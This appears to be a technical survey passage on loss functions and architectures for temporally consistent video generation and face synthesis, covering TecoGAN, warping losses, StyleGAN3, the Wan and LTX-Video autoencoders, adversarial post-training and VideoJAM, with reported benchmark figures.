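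In a user study, 50 people per clip watched pairs of results next to the real video and chose the closer match. The videos looped and could not be paused, which drew attention to motion rather than individual frames. On a scale that sets bicubic enlargement to 0, TecoGAN scored 3.26 and DUF 2.93. TecoGAN came first on three of the four clips, but DUF scored higher on the fourth, which shows people walking, by 3.18 to 2.69. Chu and colleagues think TecoGAN lost on that clip partly because it can invent unexpected details in faces.

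The Trump and Obama videos are closer to deepfakes. CycleGAN, which learns from single images, is trained to translate each person's face into the other's and back. Given video of Trump, it produced an almost motionless Obama and encoded Trump's expressions in tiny differences between the frames, from which it could still reconstruct Trump. This kept its cycle-consistency loss low even though the Obama video was useless.

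TecoGAN produced correct blinks, and viewers preferred it to both CycleGAN and RecycleGAN, a version of CycleGAN with an added network that predicts the next frame. *Preserving Semantic and Temporal Consistency for Unpaired Video-to-Video Translation* (2019), which trains with a masked warping loss, tied with TecoGAN on tLP. TecoGAN's eyes, eyebrows and wrinkles are sharper in the example frames, but the viewers did not compare these two systems.

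### How a warping loss fails

In the table, bicubic enlargement has the lowest warping error, well below that of real video. Errors in the flow estimate increase the warping error of a sharp video more than that of a blurred one. For example, if the brightness of skin alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 from pixel to pixel and the flow is wrong by one pixel, a perfectly steady output has an error of 0.2 everywhere, while a smooth patch at 0.5 has none.

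*Video Demoireing with Relation-Based Temporal Consistency* (2022) shows the effect in training. Its task is to remove the ripple patterns that appear when someone films a screen. A flow-based loss gave the best warping error but heavily blurred grass and cracks in stone, and increasing the weight of that loss made the image scores worse. *Go-with-the-Flow* (2025) reports low warping errors for portrait videos that have long blurry streaks.

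A frozen video can also satisfy the warping loss if the flow is measured between the output frames, as *Taming Real-World Space-Time Video Super-Resolution with One-Step Diffusion* (2026) does. When those frames are identical, both the flow and the warping loss are zero, and only the other loss terms, which compare the output with the true frames, prevent this. If the flow comes from the real or target video instead, the warping loss penalises a frozen face wherever its texture should have moved, but it does not penalise a featureless face.

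The loss also penalizes correct output where something comes into view. Suppose a hand with brightness 0.3 moves away from a cheek with brightness 0.7. The previous frame doesn't show the part of the cheek that was covered, so warping fills the gap with a copy of the hand. The error there is then 0.4 for the correct output and 0 for an output that leaves a ghost of the hand on the cheek.

A mask removes this false penalty. The exponential mask from *Learning Blind Video Temporal Consistency* gives the uncovered pixels almost no weight. Another method follows the flow from one frame to the next and back. A point that does not return to where it started was probably hidden in one of the frames, so the program leaves it out.

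Masks do not stop the loss from favouring blur in the remaining pixels. They also exclude newly uncovered pixels from the loss, such as the teeth at the moment the lips part. The loss can keep the teeth steady from the next frame on, but another loss has to make them look right.

When scoring a video, *Toward Accurate and Temporally Consistent Video Restoration from Raw Data* (2023) subtracts the change that remains between real frames after warping, so a blurred video no longer gets a better score for lacking the natural variation of real footage. This calculation requires the true video, as tOF and tLP do in super-resolution.

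### Detail that sticks to the screen

Detail in a generated face can be sharp and steady but fail to move with the face. In animations made with StyleGAN2, the generator on which Xu and colleagues built their face swapper, hair and other fine texture often stay at the same pixels while the head moves. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, call this texture sticking. They made it visible by averaging many slightly different images of the same animal. The fur should have blurred evenly, but parts stayed sharp because they had not moved with the animal.

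Fine detail should move with the coarser features beneath it, as pores move with the nose. StyleGAN2 can instead fix detail to pixel positions on the screen, using position information from the image's edges and from the random noise it adds at each pixel. Aliasing, which occurs when a pattern is too fine for the pixel grid, is a subtler source of this information.

For example, suppose a feature varies along a row of pixels as a smooth wave that repeats every two pixels and is sampled as 1, −1, 1, −1. Networks commonly apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The row then becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, with an average of 0.5. If the wave moves by half a pixel, every sample falls where the wave crosses zero, so the average is 0. The feature's strength therefore depends on its position relative to the pixel grid, and later layers can use this to locate the grid.

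Karras and colleagues double the resolution before this step and reduce it afterwards with a filter that removes detail too fine for the grid. In the example, doubling alone keeps the average between 0.25 and 0.35 wherever the wave lies. They also remove the noise, add a margin around the image and replace the generator's fixed starting grid with smooth waves that a program can shift by any amount.

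The aim is equivariance, meaning that shifting the generator's input shifts the finished image by the same amount and changes nothing else. Karras and colleagues measured the remaining difference in decibels, with higher values for smaller differences:

| Generator, with changes added in turn | FID | Shift score |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with a movable input | 4.79 | 16.2 dB |
| No noise, simpler design, margins, better enlargement filters | 6.02 | 24.6 dB |
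| Filtering around each ReLU step | 6.35 | 30.6 dB |
| Stronger filtering in all but the finest layers | 4.78 | 43.9 dB |
| Filters suited to each layer (StyleGAN3) | 4.62 | 63.0 dB |

The first score corresponds to a typical error of 15 per cent of the brightness range, and the last to 0.07 per cent. Image quality fell at first, then recovered. Putting the noise back into the finished generator reduced the shift score to 24.5 dB. At full size, StyleGAN3 took 42 per cent more computing time to train.

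The training images were stills and the discriminator stayed the same, so training used no loss for flicker or motion. One of StyleGAN2's loss terms may even have encouraged sticking, because it penalised changes in the image when the code changed, and detail that stays in place changes fewer pixels than detail that moves.

In faces generated by StyleGAN3, the teeth still did not move correctly when the head turned. Karras and colleagues suspect the cause is the discriminator, which may have learned to associate front teeth at certain pixels with real images. If so, even a generator that can move everything correctly learns to misplace the teeth, because this lowers its adversarial loss.

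### Recent combinations of losses

Maksymiv and Rak (2025), in *Pitfalls of Training Generative Models for Video*, trained the same GAN with five combinations of losses. The network received the first frame of a clip of human action and predicted the next few. The temporal loss penalizes generated frames whose motion differs from the flow in the real video. PSNR measures squared error on a logarithmic scale, where higher values mean smaller errors. The steadiness score runs from 0 to 1.

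| Loss | PSNR | LPIPS | Steadiness | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 24.5 | 0.289 | 0.67 | 210.5 |
| + reconstruction | 28.7 | 0.341 | 0.72 | 189.4 |
| + perceptual | 26.1 | 0.225 | 0.69 | 180.2 |
| + reconstruction and temporal | 27.4 | 0.278 | 0.81 | 175.0 |
| + all three | 27.0 | 0.236 | 0.79 | 168.3 |

Reconstruction loss gave the most accurate pixels and the worst perceptual score, as expected from blurry output. The temporal loss made the video steadier and also improved LPIPS, although it lowered PSNR. This goes against the demoiréing result, perhaps because the adversarial loss kept the frames sharp. The full combination had the best FVD but was not the best on any other metric.

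The evidence is limited. The steadiness score warps frames along the real video's flow, much as the temporal loss does, so it favours networks trained with that loss. The test set had 50 videos, a small number for a reliable FVD. The training clips were only four frames long, too short to show the kind of drift that TecoGAN's ping-pong loss addresses.

Current video generators still use discriminators to train their decoders, and warping losses are being used again in diffusion models that restore damaged or low-resolution video in one step. Applying a loss to the finished video during training takes a lot of computation when a diffusion model needs many steps to produce it. A one-step model produces the video immediately, so developers can compare its frames directly.

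Their versions of the loss differ mainly in how they handle flow errors and blur. *OS-DiffVSR* (2025) uses an exponential mask, and *DiffST* (2026) compares frames in both directions. *DiffVC-RT* (2026), a video compression system, adds a second warping loss on network features because the pixel version causes blur.

Guo, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Redundancy Reduction in Diffusion Models for Efficient Video Super-Resolution*, tested what each loss contributed to OASIS, their adaptation of the video generator Wan2.1. With only a reconstruction loss on the compressed video, the warping error was 2.07. Adding pixel and perceptual losses reduced it to 1.54, and adding an unmasked warping loss with a weight of 0.1 reduced it to 1.13. LPIPS barely changed in the last step, from 0.343 to 0.342, so there was no sign of added blur. Both the low weight and the input video, which already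 determines much of the picture, may explain this.

Choosing by warping error alone would still have led to the wrong system. On the same test videos, a rival called STAR had the lowest error, 0.61, but scored only 0.21 on DOVER, a measure of video quality for which higher is better. The finished OASIS had an error of 0.87 and a DOVER score of 0.72. Part of its steadiness came from its architecture. Guo and colleagues reduced the error from 1.13 to 0.87, without changing the losses, by restricting parts of the network to single frames or small neighbourhoods in space and time.

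## Wan and LTX: adversarial and perceptual losses in current video generators

Most current video generators are diffusion models, and their main training loss is the squared error of flow matching. Developers still use perceptual and adversarial losses to train the network that turns the generator's compressed output into pixels. Since 2025, they have also used adversarial training to cut the number of denoising steps from dozens to one or two.

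### An autoencoder and a transformer

Wan and LTX each consist of two separately trained networks. A video autoencoder first learns to compress real videos into latents and decode them. A diffusion transformer then learns to turn noise into such latents. The transformer divides the latent into small blocks called tokens and uses an operation called attention to compare every token with every other. An eye in the last frame can therefore depend directly on the same eye in the first. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens, so working on compressed video saves a lot of computation.

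The autoencoder stays fixed while the transformer trains, and its decoder sets the limit on fine facial detail. The flow-matching loss compares only latents, so it does not measure whether a tooth looks blurred in the finished picture. It is also only weakly sensitive to wrong motion, a problem that VideoJAM addresses. At best, the transformer produces latents like those of real videos. If the autoencoder smears teeth when it compresses and decodes real footage, even a perfect transformer would give smeared teeth.

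### Wan's autoencoder

*Wan* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's open video model, describes an autoencoder with 127 million parameters, compared with 14 billion in the larger transformer. The autoencoder consists mainly of causal 3D convolutions. A convolution computes each value from a small neighbourhood in the previous layer. In three dimensions, that neighbourhood covers width, height and time, so the features can record change as well as appearance. "Causal" means that the neighbourhood includes only the current and earlier frames. The autoencoder can therefore process a long video in pieces, carrying the last features of each piece over to the next so that no seam appears between them.

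Training has three stages. The developers first train an autoencoder on still images. They then extend it to three dimensions and train it on clips of five frames, at 128 by 128 pixels, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = 3\,\mathcal{L}_{1} + 3\,\mathcal{L}_{LPIPS} + 0.000003\,\mathcal{L}_{KL}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the absolute pixel error, $\mathcal{L}_{LPIPS}$ is a perceptual loss and $\mathcal{L}_{KL}$ is the variational autoencoder's penalty on its latents. In the last stage, the developers switch to high-quality videos of various sizes and lengths and add an adversarial loss. The discriminator is also three-dimensional, so, like TecoGAN's, it processes several frames together and can penalise flicker.

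No loss term compares neighbouring frames directly. An autoencoder needs such a term less than a face swapper does, because its output is compared with the true video, so flicker already counts as an error. In the example pictures, Wan's autoencoder blurs and distorts the area around the lips less than rival autoencoders do. The numerical test on 200 videos measured only speed and pixel error, so it does not show how much the adversarial stage improved faces.

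The training data for the whole model also affects faces. The developers discarded about half of the candidate material, including blurred footage and synthetic images. They had found that even a share of generated images below 10 per cent could noticeably harm the model. They also reduced the share of interviews and video chats, which many deepfakes imitate. This footage is high in quality but contains little motion.

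### How much of a face fits in the latent

Wan's autoencoder encodes the first frame separately and turns each later block of 8 by 8 pixels and four frames into one latent position with 16 numbers. Each block has 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers, so the compression is 48 to 1. LTX-Video, an open generator from the company Lightricks, uses much larger blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and eight frames, with 128 numbers for each position (HaCohen, Chiprut and colleagues, *LTX-Video*, 2025).

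For a small face of 64 by 64 pixels that lines up with the grid, this works out as follows:

| | Wan | LTX-Video |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels per latent position | 256 | 8,192 |
| Numbers per latent position | 16 | 128 |
| Compression | 48 to 1 | 192 to 1 |
| Latent positions across the face | 8 × 8 | 2 × 2 |
| Numbers for the face over eight frames | 2,048 | 512 |
| Pixels per transformer token | 1,024 | 8,192 |

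An eye on this face might be 13 pixels wide and 5 high, about the area covered by one position in Wan's latent. In LTX-Video, one position covers the eye, the eyebrow, and part of the nose and cheek. The decoder also uses neighbouring positions, so the boundaries are not strict, but the latent still has few numbers to describe all these features.

Both models also compress time. Each latent time step covers four frames in Wan, which is a quarter of a second at the 16 frames per second of its training clips, and eight frames in LTX-Video, which is a third of a second at 24 frames per second. A quick blink can begin and end within one step, and the decoder then has to reconstruct the whole movement from a single set of numbers.

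The larger blocks make LTX-Video fast. A clip of 121 frames at 768 by 512 pixels comes to 6,144 tokens, whereas Wan's scheme would need 47,616 tokens and about 60 times as many comparisons between them. HaCohen and colleagues generated such a five-second clip in two seconds on one H100 graphics processor. In their survey, 20 people preferred LTX-Video to models of similar size in 85 per cent of comparisons for videos generated from text, and in 91 per cent for videos generated from an image.

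### LTX-Video's discriminator and denoising decoder

At this level of compression, the usual combination of losses gave poor results. HaCohen and colleagues report that squared error often blurred the output and that a perceptual loss reduced the blur but could add false texture, particularly in fast motion. An ordinary discriminator also worked poorly because it is given a picture without context, so it cannot distinguish whether a soft patch is a decoding error or was out of focus in the original video.

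LTX-Video's **reconstruction GAN** gives the discriminator both the original and the decoded version and trains it to identify which is which. Because the discriminator can compare the two, blur that was already in the original background no longer marks the decoded version as fake, while skin that has lost its pores is easy to detect.

HaCohen and colleagues say that the discriminator thereby also acts as a reconstruction loss, but this is only partly true. For the skin detail that is +1 or −1 with equal chance, the discriminator can always tell a blurred output of 0 from the original. But if the decoder makes a random sharp guess and gets it wrong, the pair has one light and one dark spot. Either order is equally likely, so the discriminator can do no better than chance. Other losses therefore have to penalise detail that is plausible but wrong.

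LTX-Video's autoencoder therefore keeps squared error and LPIPS, and adds a wavelet loss. A wavelet transform separates gradual changes from abrupt ones across width, height and time. The loss is the absolute difference between the transforms of the original and the decoded video, so it penalizes errors in fine texture and in rapid change between frames. The evidence for the new discriminator is an example frame with fast motion, where the discriminator removes most of the visible errors.

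The decoder has a second task. A diffusion model takes a limited number of steps, so its latents usually retain some error, and a decoder trained only on clean latents can turn that error into visible faults. HaCohen and colleagues trained theirs on latents that still contain noise:

$$\hat y = g(x_t, t), \qquad 0.8 \le t \le 1$$

The transformer stops denoising shortly before the end, for instance at time 0.95, and the decoder removes the remaining noise while it produces the pixels. This last step can be trained with pixel, perceptual and adversarial losses, which the transformer's training cannot use. The decoder can therefore learn to generate fine detail that the latent is too small to hold. In an internal study, viewers strongly preferred the results to those of a decoder that did no denoising, especially in videos with a lot of motion, though HaCohen and colleagues give no percentages.

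Invented detail also has to stay the same from frame to frame. LTX-Video's decoder adds random noise at several layers to make texture more varied, a technique from StyleGAN. In StyleGAN2, such noise contributed to texture sticking to the screen instead of moving with the face, and the same could happen in LTX-Video.

Its successor, *LTX-2* (HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues, 2026), builds on the same latent space, adds sound, and uses higher resolution to fit more facial detail into the latent. The model first generates the scene at about half a megapixel, which sets the composition and motion. A second network enlarges the latent, and the main model then refines it in overlapping tiles, adding detail such as skin texture. At the final 1080p resolution, the 64-pixel face is about 130 pixels wide and covers roughly 16 latent positions instead of four.

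LTX-2 refines each tile independently and blends the overlaps, so neighbouring tiles could still contain details that don't match. At 720p, one denoising step took 1.22 seconds, compared with 22.30 for the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2. LTX-2 can generate 20 seconds of video, but longer sequences may drift.

### Adversarial training after diffusion

Flow matching's squared error favours an average of the possible videos, so a diffusion model needs many steps to narrow them down. A model that has to finish in one step cannot do this, so training it with squared error alone produces blurry video.

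An adversarial loss can make that single step sharp. *One-Forcing* (2026) traces the approach to Adversarial Diffusion Distillation, a 2024 method for images. In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) applied it to Seaweed, a ByteDance video model that normally takes 25 steps. They first trained a copy with squared error to reach the result in one step. Its videos were very blurry, but it was a workable starting point for training against a discriminator that compared its latents with those of real videos. Earlier methods had mostly trained the fast model to imitate the slow one, which limits its quality to that of the slow model.

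The discriminator was a second copy of the diffusion model, so each network had 8 billion parameters. Training collapsed unless the discriminator had a gradient penalty, as SimSwap's does. Computing that penalty exactly requires gradients of gradients, which the software for such large models did not support. Lin and colleagues instead add faint random noise $n$ to a real latent $x_1$ and penalise the change in the discriminator's score:

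$$\mathcal{L}_{aR1} = \big(D(x_1) - D(x_1 + n)\big)^2$$

For weak noise, this averages to the noise variance times the squared gradient length, so it has the same effect as the exact penalty. Without this penalty, the discriminator soon separated real from generated latents perfectly and the generator produced plates of colour.

The finished model generates the latent for two seconds of 1280 by 720 video in two seconds on one H100. Raters compared its output with the original model's 25-step output. The scores in the table are percentages of all comparisons, including ties, and a positive score means that more raters preferred the faster model. Structure refers to whether objects and bodies have the right form.

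| Faster model | Visual fidelity | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Images, one step | +37.2 | −13.1 |
| Video, one step | +10.4 | −38.5 |
| Video, two steps | +32.3 | −31.3 |

The fast model was better at texture and realism but worse at form, and it followed the prompt less closely. Much of the gain in realism came from removing an overexposed, oversaturated look caused by classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's influence at each step of the original model. The improvement therefore does not mean that one-step generation is inherently sharper than 25-step generation.

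Lin and colleagues suspect that the structural errors arise because a one-step network has too little capacity to switch abruptly between different results. When they changed the input noise gradually, the 25-step model jumped from one image to another, while the one-step model passed through malformed images in between. In the simple example of skin detail, if the output changes smoothly from −1 to +1 as the noise changes, some noise inputs must give values near 0, which no real skin has.

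### Generating frame by frame in real time

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation*, adapted the method to produce four frames at a time, each group building on the previous ones. On one H100, the model reached 24 frames per second at 736 by 416 pixels, with a delay of 0.16 seconds. One application is a form of live reenactment, in which the user supplies a picture of a person and a sequence of poses, and the model animates the person to match. It followed the poses more accurately than four of the five systems it was compared with.

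During training, the model has to continue from its own output, including any faults. A version that always continued from real frames drifted badly after only a few frames. *AAD-1* (2026) explains that such training is hard to start because early one-step predictions are far from real video and the error compounds as each frame builds on the last. It adds a warm-up phase that brings the predictions close enough to real footage for the discriminator to give useful feedback.

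An adversarial loss has an advantage for long videos because it doesn't need a matching real video for each generated one. Single shots in most training collections average only about eight seconds. Lin and colleagues had their model generate a full minute of video and used the discriminator to compare overlapping segments of about ten seconds with ordinary real clips.

They scored the results with VBench:

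| Length and model | Frame quality | Subject consistency | Amount of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, diffusion | 66.08 | 94.58 | 52.52 |
| 5 seconds, adversarial | 66.58 | 96.22 | 42.44 |
| 60 seconds, diffusion | 60.49 | 82.38 | 66.26 |
| 60 seconds, adversarial | 62.16 | 87.15 | 76.50 |

In the short clips, the subject consistency score rose but motion fell, and less motion by itself tends to raise that score. In the one-minute videos, the scores for consistency and motion both rose, so reduced motion cannot explain the better consistency.

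These drawbacks match the temporal consistency dilemma. Once a defect appeared, it could persist for a long time, because the discriminator also penalised the sudden change needed to correct it. The discriminator received only short segments, so nothing required a face at the end of the minute to match the face at the start. The model had difficulty keeping subjects and scenes consistent.

Later systems combine the adversarial loss with others. *SeedVR2* (2025) uses adversarial post-training to restore damaged video in one step. *Uncertainty-Aware Consistency Distillation for Few-Step Video Generation* (2026) adds a feature-matching loss, which compares the features of generated and corresponding real videos inside the original diffusion transformer. It also aligns the discriminator's features with those of DINOv2, a pretrained image network, to reduce content drift.

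### FastFrames: a decoder loss with explicit motion terms

Once a generator needs only one or two steps, decoding becomes the slowest part. *FastFrames* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured a two-step model based on Wan that took 272 milliseconds to produce four frames, including 147 milliseconds in Wan's decoder. Their replacement decoder takes about one millisecond because it does almost all its work on the transformer's coarse grid and expands each token into pixels only at the end.

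They first tried a single linear layer, trained with squared error to copy the output of Wan's decoder. The scenes were recognisable but blurred. The final version has three convolutional blocks before the linear layer and a loss with five terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_1 + 5\,\mathcal{L}_{MSE} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{grad} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{temp} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{motion}$$

The first two terms are absolute and squared pixel errors, and $\mathcal{L}_{grad}$ compares the differences between neighbouring pixels. With $y$ for the output of Wan's decoder, the two terms that concern time are averages over all pixels and frames of

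$$\mathcal{L}_{temp}:\ \big|(\hat y_n - \hat y_{n-1}) - (y_n - y_{n-1})\big|$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{motion}:\ \big(1 + 10\,|y_n - y_{n-1}|\big)\,|\hat y_n - y_n|$$

The frame-difference term penalises movement that the target does not show and a frozen output where the target moves. Unlike a warping loss, it needs no optical flow, because the target contains exactly the same motion. The motion term gives more weight to errors where the target changes. On the −1 to 1 scale used here, a pixel whose brightness changes by 0.2 counts three times as much as a still one.

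The weights make the flicker penalty surprisingly small. If a still patch of skin is 0.1 too bright in every frame, its total loss is 0.15. If the patch instead alternates between 0.1 too bright and 0.1 too dark, the loss is 0.16, although a viewer would find the flicker far more disturbing. If the skin changes by 0.2 between frames and the error is a steady 0.1, the loss is 0.25. This loss therefore penalizes errors in moving regions much more than it penalizes flicker in still ones.

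A second training stage adds an adversarial loss with 10,000 real videos. The discriminator uses features from DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2, and has separate spatial and temporal parts. The temporal part receives each patch's features and their change since the previous frame, so it can reject unnatural change even where the pixel loss is low.

With everything else unchanged, replacing Wan's decoder with Chou and colleagues' raised the total VBench score from 84.11 to 84.16, a smaller change than the variation between random seeds. FVD improved slightly. A score trained on human preferences still favoured Wan's decoder, so Chou and colleagues recommend Wan's when speed matters less. Their decoder also needs separate training for each generator. Together with other optimisations, it reduced the total delay to 36 milliseconds on a B200, a newer graphics processor.

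### Patch boundaries without an autoencoder

A generator can also predict pixels directly, without an autoencoder. *PixelUMM* (Wei, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides the video into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and four frames. One linear layer turns each block into a token, and another turns the transformer's output back into pixels. This removes the autoencoder's limit on detail, but each token must still represent 1,024 pixels. In the paper's tests, larger blocks generally led to a higher training loss.

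The last layer converts each token separately, so it does not smooth the boundaries between neighbouring blocks. Under strong guidance, a faint grid appeared in smooth areas such as sky and walls. Evenly lit skin could show the same fault.

Wei and colleagues measured it on videos from 72 prompts. Brightness differences between neighbouring pixels were 7.8 per cent larger at block edges than the video's average. Changes between frames were 16 per cent larger than average at the boundaries between four-frame blocks. At 24 frames per second, this produces a slight flicker six times a second, caused by the network's layout.

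Convolutional output layers reduce the visible boundaries between blocks because they combine information from neighbouring blocks. A design modelled on Wan's decoder almost eliminated the boundaries, but it needed 17 times the computation of the linear layer and produced blurrier video. Another convolutional design needed less computation and produced sharper video, but left slight boundaries. The released model still uses the linear layer because changing it would have required further training.

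## VideoJAM: a training loss that barely notices frame order

The transformers in Wan and LTX-Video learn from the squared error of flow matching, which has no separate term for how one frame follows another. *VideoJAM* (Chefer, Singer and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this loss depends on frame order, then changed the training so that the model must also predict motion.

### The shuffling experiment

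VideoJAM tested DiT-4B, a diffusion transformer with 4 billion parameters, on 35,000 training videos. The researchers added noise to each video to match a random step between 0 and 99 of the generation process, where step 0 is pure noise. They then measured the model's loss before and after shuffling the frames at random. If the model relied on frame order, its loss should have risen after the shuffle.

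Up to about step 60, the loss hardly changed. A second experiment, which relied on example clips rather than measurements, suggested that these steps settle the coarse motion. Chefer and colleagues added noise to videos to match step 20, 60 or 80 and let the model complete the remaining steps. From step 20, the whole video changed. From step 60, the coarse motion and layout survived, but colours and textures could still change. From step 80, motion and appearance stayed the same.

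### Why colour and texture dominate squared error

Squared error is a sum over frames, and a sum does not depend on order. If $\pi$ is any reordering of the frames, then

$$\sum_n \lVert \hat y_{\pi(n)} - y_{\pi(n)}\rVert^2 = \sum_n \lVert \hat y_n - y_n\rVert^2$$

A network that cleaned up each frame separately would therefore have the same loss before and after the frames were shuffled. The loss can rise only if the network uses other frames to work out what a frame contains and makes larger errors when those frames are in the wrong order.

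Flow matching compares directions, but the error in a direction is just a rescaled error in the clean video. The network's prediction at time $t$ implies an estimate of that video, $\hat x_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$, and

$$v_\theta - (x_1 - x_0) = \frac{\hat x_1 - x_1}{1-t}$$

Early in generation, this estimate is wrong about much more than motion. Suppose the network has not yet determined whether a room is bright or dim, and its brightness is off by 0.2 everywhere, which gives a mean squared error of 0.04. Now suppose the brightness is right, but the mouth opens at the wrong moment. If the mouth covers 2 per cent of the picture and its pixels are off by 0.5 in a quarter of the frames, the error is 0.00125. That is 32 times smaller, although a viewer would notice the mouth first. The real loss compares latents instead of pixels, but small moving regions contribute similarly little to it.

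### Predicting motion together with appearance

VideoJAM keeps the squared error and gives the model a second picture to predict, in which colour represents motion. A program called RAFT estimates the optical flow of each training video. If a pixel moves by $(a,b)$ between two frames of height $H$ and width $W$, its direction and strength of motion are

$$\alpha = \operatorname{arctan2}(b,a), \qquad m = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}{0.15\sqrt{H^2+W^2}}\right\}$$

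The direction $\alpha$ determines the colour and the strength $m$ determines the opacity. At the training resolution, 256 by 256 pixels, a movement of 54 pixels or more has full strength. A one-pixel lip movement has a strength of about 0.02, so small facial movements are barely visible.

Because the result is an ordinary colour video, the existing autoencoder can compress it into a latent $d_1$. Training mixes this latent with noise $d_0$ in the same way as the video, and the model receives both mixtures, $x_t$ and $d_t$, along with the text prompt $c$. Only two linear layers change shape:

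$$[v^x, v^d] = \mathcal{M}\big([x_t, d_t]\,W_{in}^{+},\ c,\ t\big)\,W_{out}^{+}$$

$\mathcal{M}$ stands for the transformer's attention blocks. The input layer $W_{in}^{+}$ gains rows of zeros for the motion signal, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. The output layer $W_{out}^{+}$ gains columns that produce the motion prediction. The new loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert v^x - (x_1-x_0)\rVert^2 + \lVert v^d - (d_1-d_0)\rVert^2\Big]$$

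The transformer computes both predictions from the same internal features, so these must describe movement as well as appearance. Shuffling the frames would completely change the correct flow picture, so the second term does depend on frame order. VideoJAM fine-tuned all the model's parameters on up to 3 million videos, less than 3 per cent of the model's original training set.

At generation, the model produces the video and its flow together from noise. Chefer and colleagues strengthen the influence of the flow with a step they call Inner-Guidance, an extension of classifier-free guidance. The model makes three predictions, one with all its inputs, one without the prompt and one without the flow, and combines them:

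$$\tilde v = v(x_t,d_t,c) + w_1\big[v(x_t,d_t,c) - v(x_t,d_t,\varnothing)\big] + w_2\big[v(x_t,d_t,c) - v(x_t,\varnothing,c)\big]$$

Each bracket isolates the effect of one input, and the weights $w_1=5$ and $w_2=3$ amplify it. Training omits the text in 30 per cent of steps and the flow in 20 per cent, so that the model can also predict with an input missing. The motion term applies only to the first 50 of the 100 generation steps, while the coarse motion is still undetermined.

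Earlier guidance formulas with two inputs assume that both come from outside the model. Here the model generates the flow itself, and its flow prediction depends on the prompt. Chefer and colleagues therefore derived their formula from a distribution that raises the probability of the flow given the video:

$$\tilde p \propto p(x_t,d_t\mid c)\; p(c\mid x_t,d_t)^{w_1}\; p(d_t\mid x_t,c)^{w_2}$$

### Comparisons and ablations

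For the main test, the researchers had a language model select 128 prompts about everyday movement, gymnastics, rotation and simple physics from data held out of training, and vary their length and detail. Five people judged each pair of videos, all reduced to the same low resolution. VideoJAM-4B was compared with its own base model, and VideoJAM-30B with its base and with commercial generators of the time:

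| Compared with | Preferred VideoJAM's motion | Preferred VideoJAM's visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| DiT-4B (base model) | 82.0% | 77.3% |
| DiT-30B (base model) | 72.7% | 74.2% |
| Runway Gen-3 | 77.3% | 76.6% |
| Sora | 68.5% | 51.7% |
| Kling 1.5 | 63.8% | 45.9% |

Part of the improvement is that the videos contain more motion. For the smaller model, VBench's score for the amount of motion rose from 38.3 to 87.5, while the smoothness score fell from 99.3 to 98.8. The larger model's videos already had more motion, and both scores improved, from 71.1 to 82.3 for motion and from 98.8 to 99.0 for smoothness.

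The ablations removed or replaced one part of VideoJAM-4B at a time. Raters preferred the full system's motion in 66.2 per cent of comparisons with a version without motion guidance, 78.1 per cent with one that used an older two-input guidance formula, and 80.2 per cent with one that generated video without any flow input.

That last figure is almost as high as the 82.0 per cent against the base model, so people saw little benefit from the fine-tuning unless the model also used flow during generation. On VBench's combined motion score, however, the base model scored 78.3, the version without flow 90.1 and the full system 93.7, so most of the gain remained without flow. The extra training may have increased the movement in the videos without making it look right. Chefer and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the same videos without the flow loss, so the effect of that loss is hard to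 separate from the effect of further training.

VideoJAM still has trouble when the moving object fills a small part of the frame, because the flow picture is faint there. It also has no explicit model of physics, and in one example a football changes direction before the player's foot touches it. None of the tests focused on lips, eyelids or other fine facial movement.

### Does the model ignore time?

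The model does not ignore time altogether, despite the shuffling result. Its videos would not be smooth if it generated each frame without regard to the others, and DiT-4B had the highest smoothness score of the four smaller models that Chefer and colleagues compared. The second experiment also shows that the early steps determine how the video will move, so the model must already be coordinating the frames during those steps.

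Noise may explain some of the insensitivity. At time 0, the input contains no trace of the video, so no network could detect a shuffle. Step 60 of 100 may also be much closer to pure noise than time 0.6, because VideoJAM generates with a linear-quadratic schedule, whose steps start tiny and grow. In the 50-step version that *Movie Gen* (2024) describes, the first 25 steps only reach time 0.1, when the mixture is still 90 per cent noise. If the later steps lengthen smoothly, step 30, which corresponds to step 60 of 100, is at about time 0.15. The VideoJAM paper does not specify whether the shuffling experiment used this spacing.

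After fine-tuning with VideoJAM, the model's loss rose sharply when the frames were shuffled. This could mean that the noisy videos contain enough information about frame order and the original model failed to use it. But the fine-tuned model also receives a noisy flow picture, and the paper doesn't state whether the measured loss includes the error in predicting flow. If it does, the loss may have risen partly because the flow in a shuffled video is chaotic and harder to predict.

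In *LikePhys*, Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025) later tested the loss with subtler changes than shuffling. They rendered pairs of videos that look alike, except that one breaks a physical law, for instance when a ball bounces too high or a shadow disappears. They added the same noise to both and counted an error whenever a model's loss was at least as high for the possible video as for the impossible one. Guessing would give an error rate of 50 per cent. The best of the 12 models, Hunyuan T2V, was wrong 43.6 per cent of the time, and the worst 60.8 per cent.

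Error rates varied widely between scenes. The 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 had an error rate of 13.3 per cent for a swinging pendulum, but 64 per cent for a flowing river. Yuan and colleagues suggest that some impossible videos have a lower loss because they are visually simpler. The preferences were similar at most noise levels, so high noise alone does not explain the poor results for these pairs.

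Hassan, Messaoud and colleagues (2026), in *Proprio*, found a stronger signal by averaging a model's error over several noise samples and giving more weight to moving regions. They paired 45 real videos with failed attempts at the same scenes by Turbo Wan2.2, a fast version of Wan, and measured that model's error on both. The error was lower for the real video in 37 pairs. The set was small and hand-picked, and real and generated videos can differ in more than physics.

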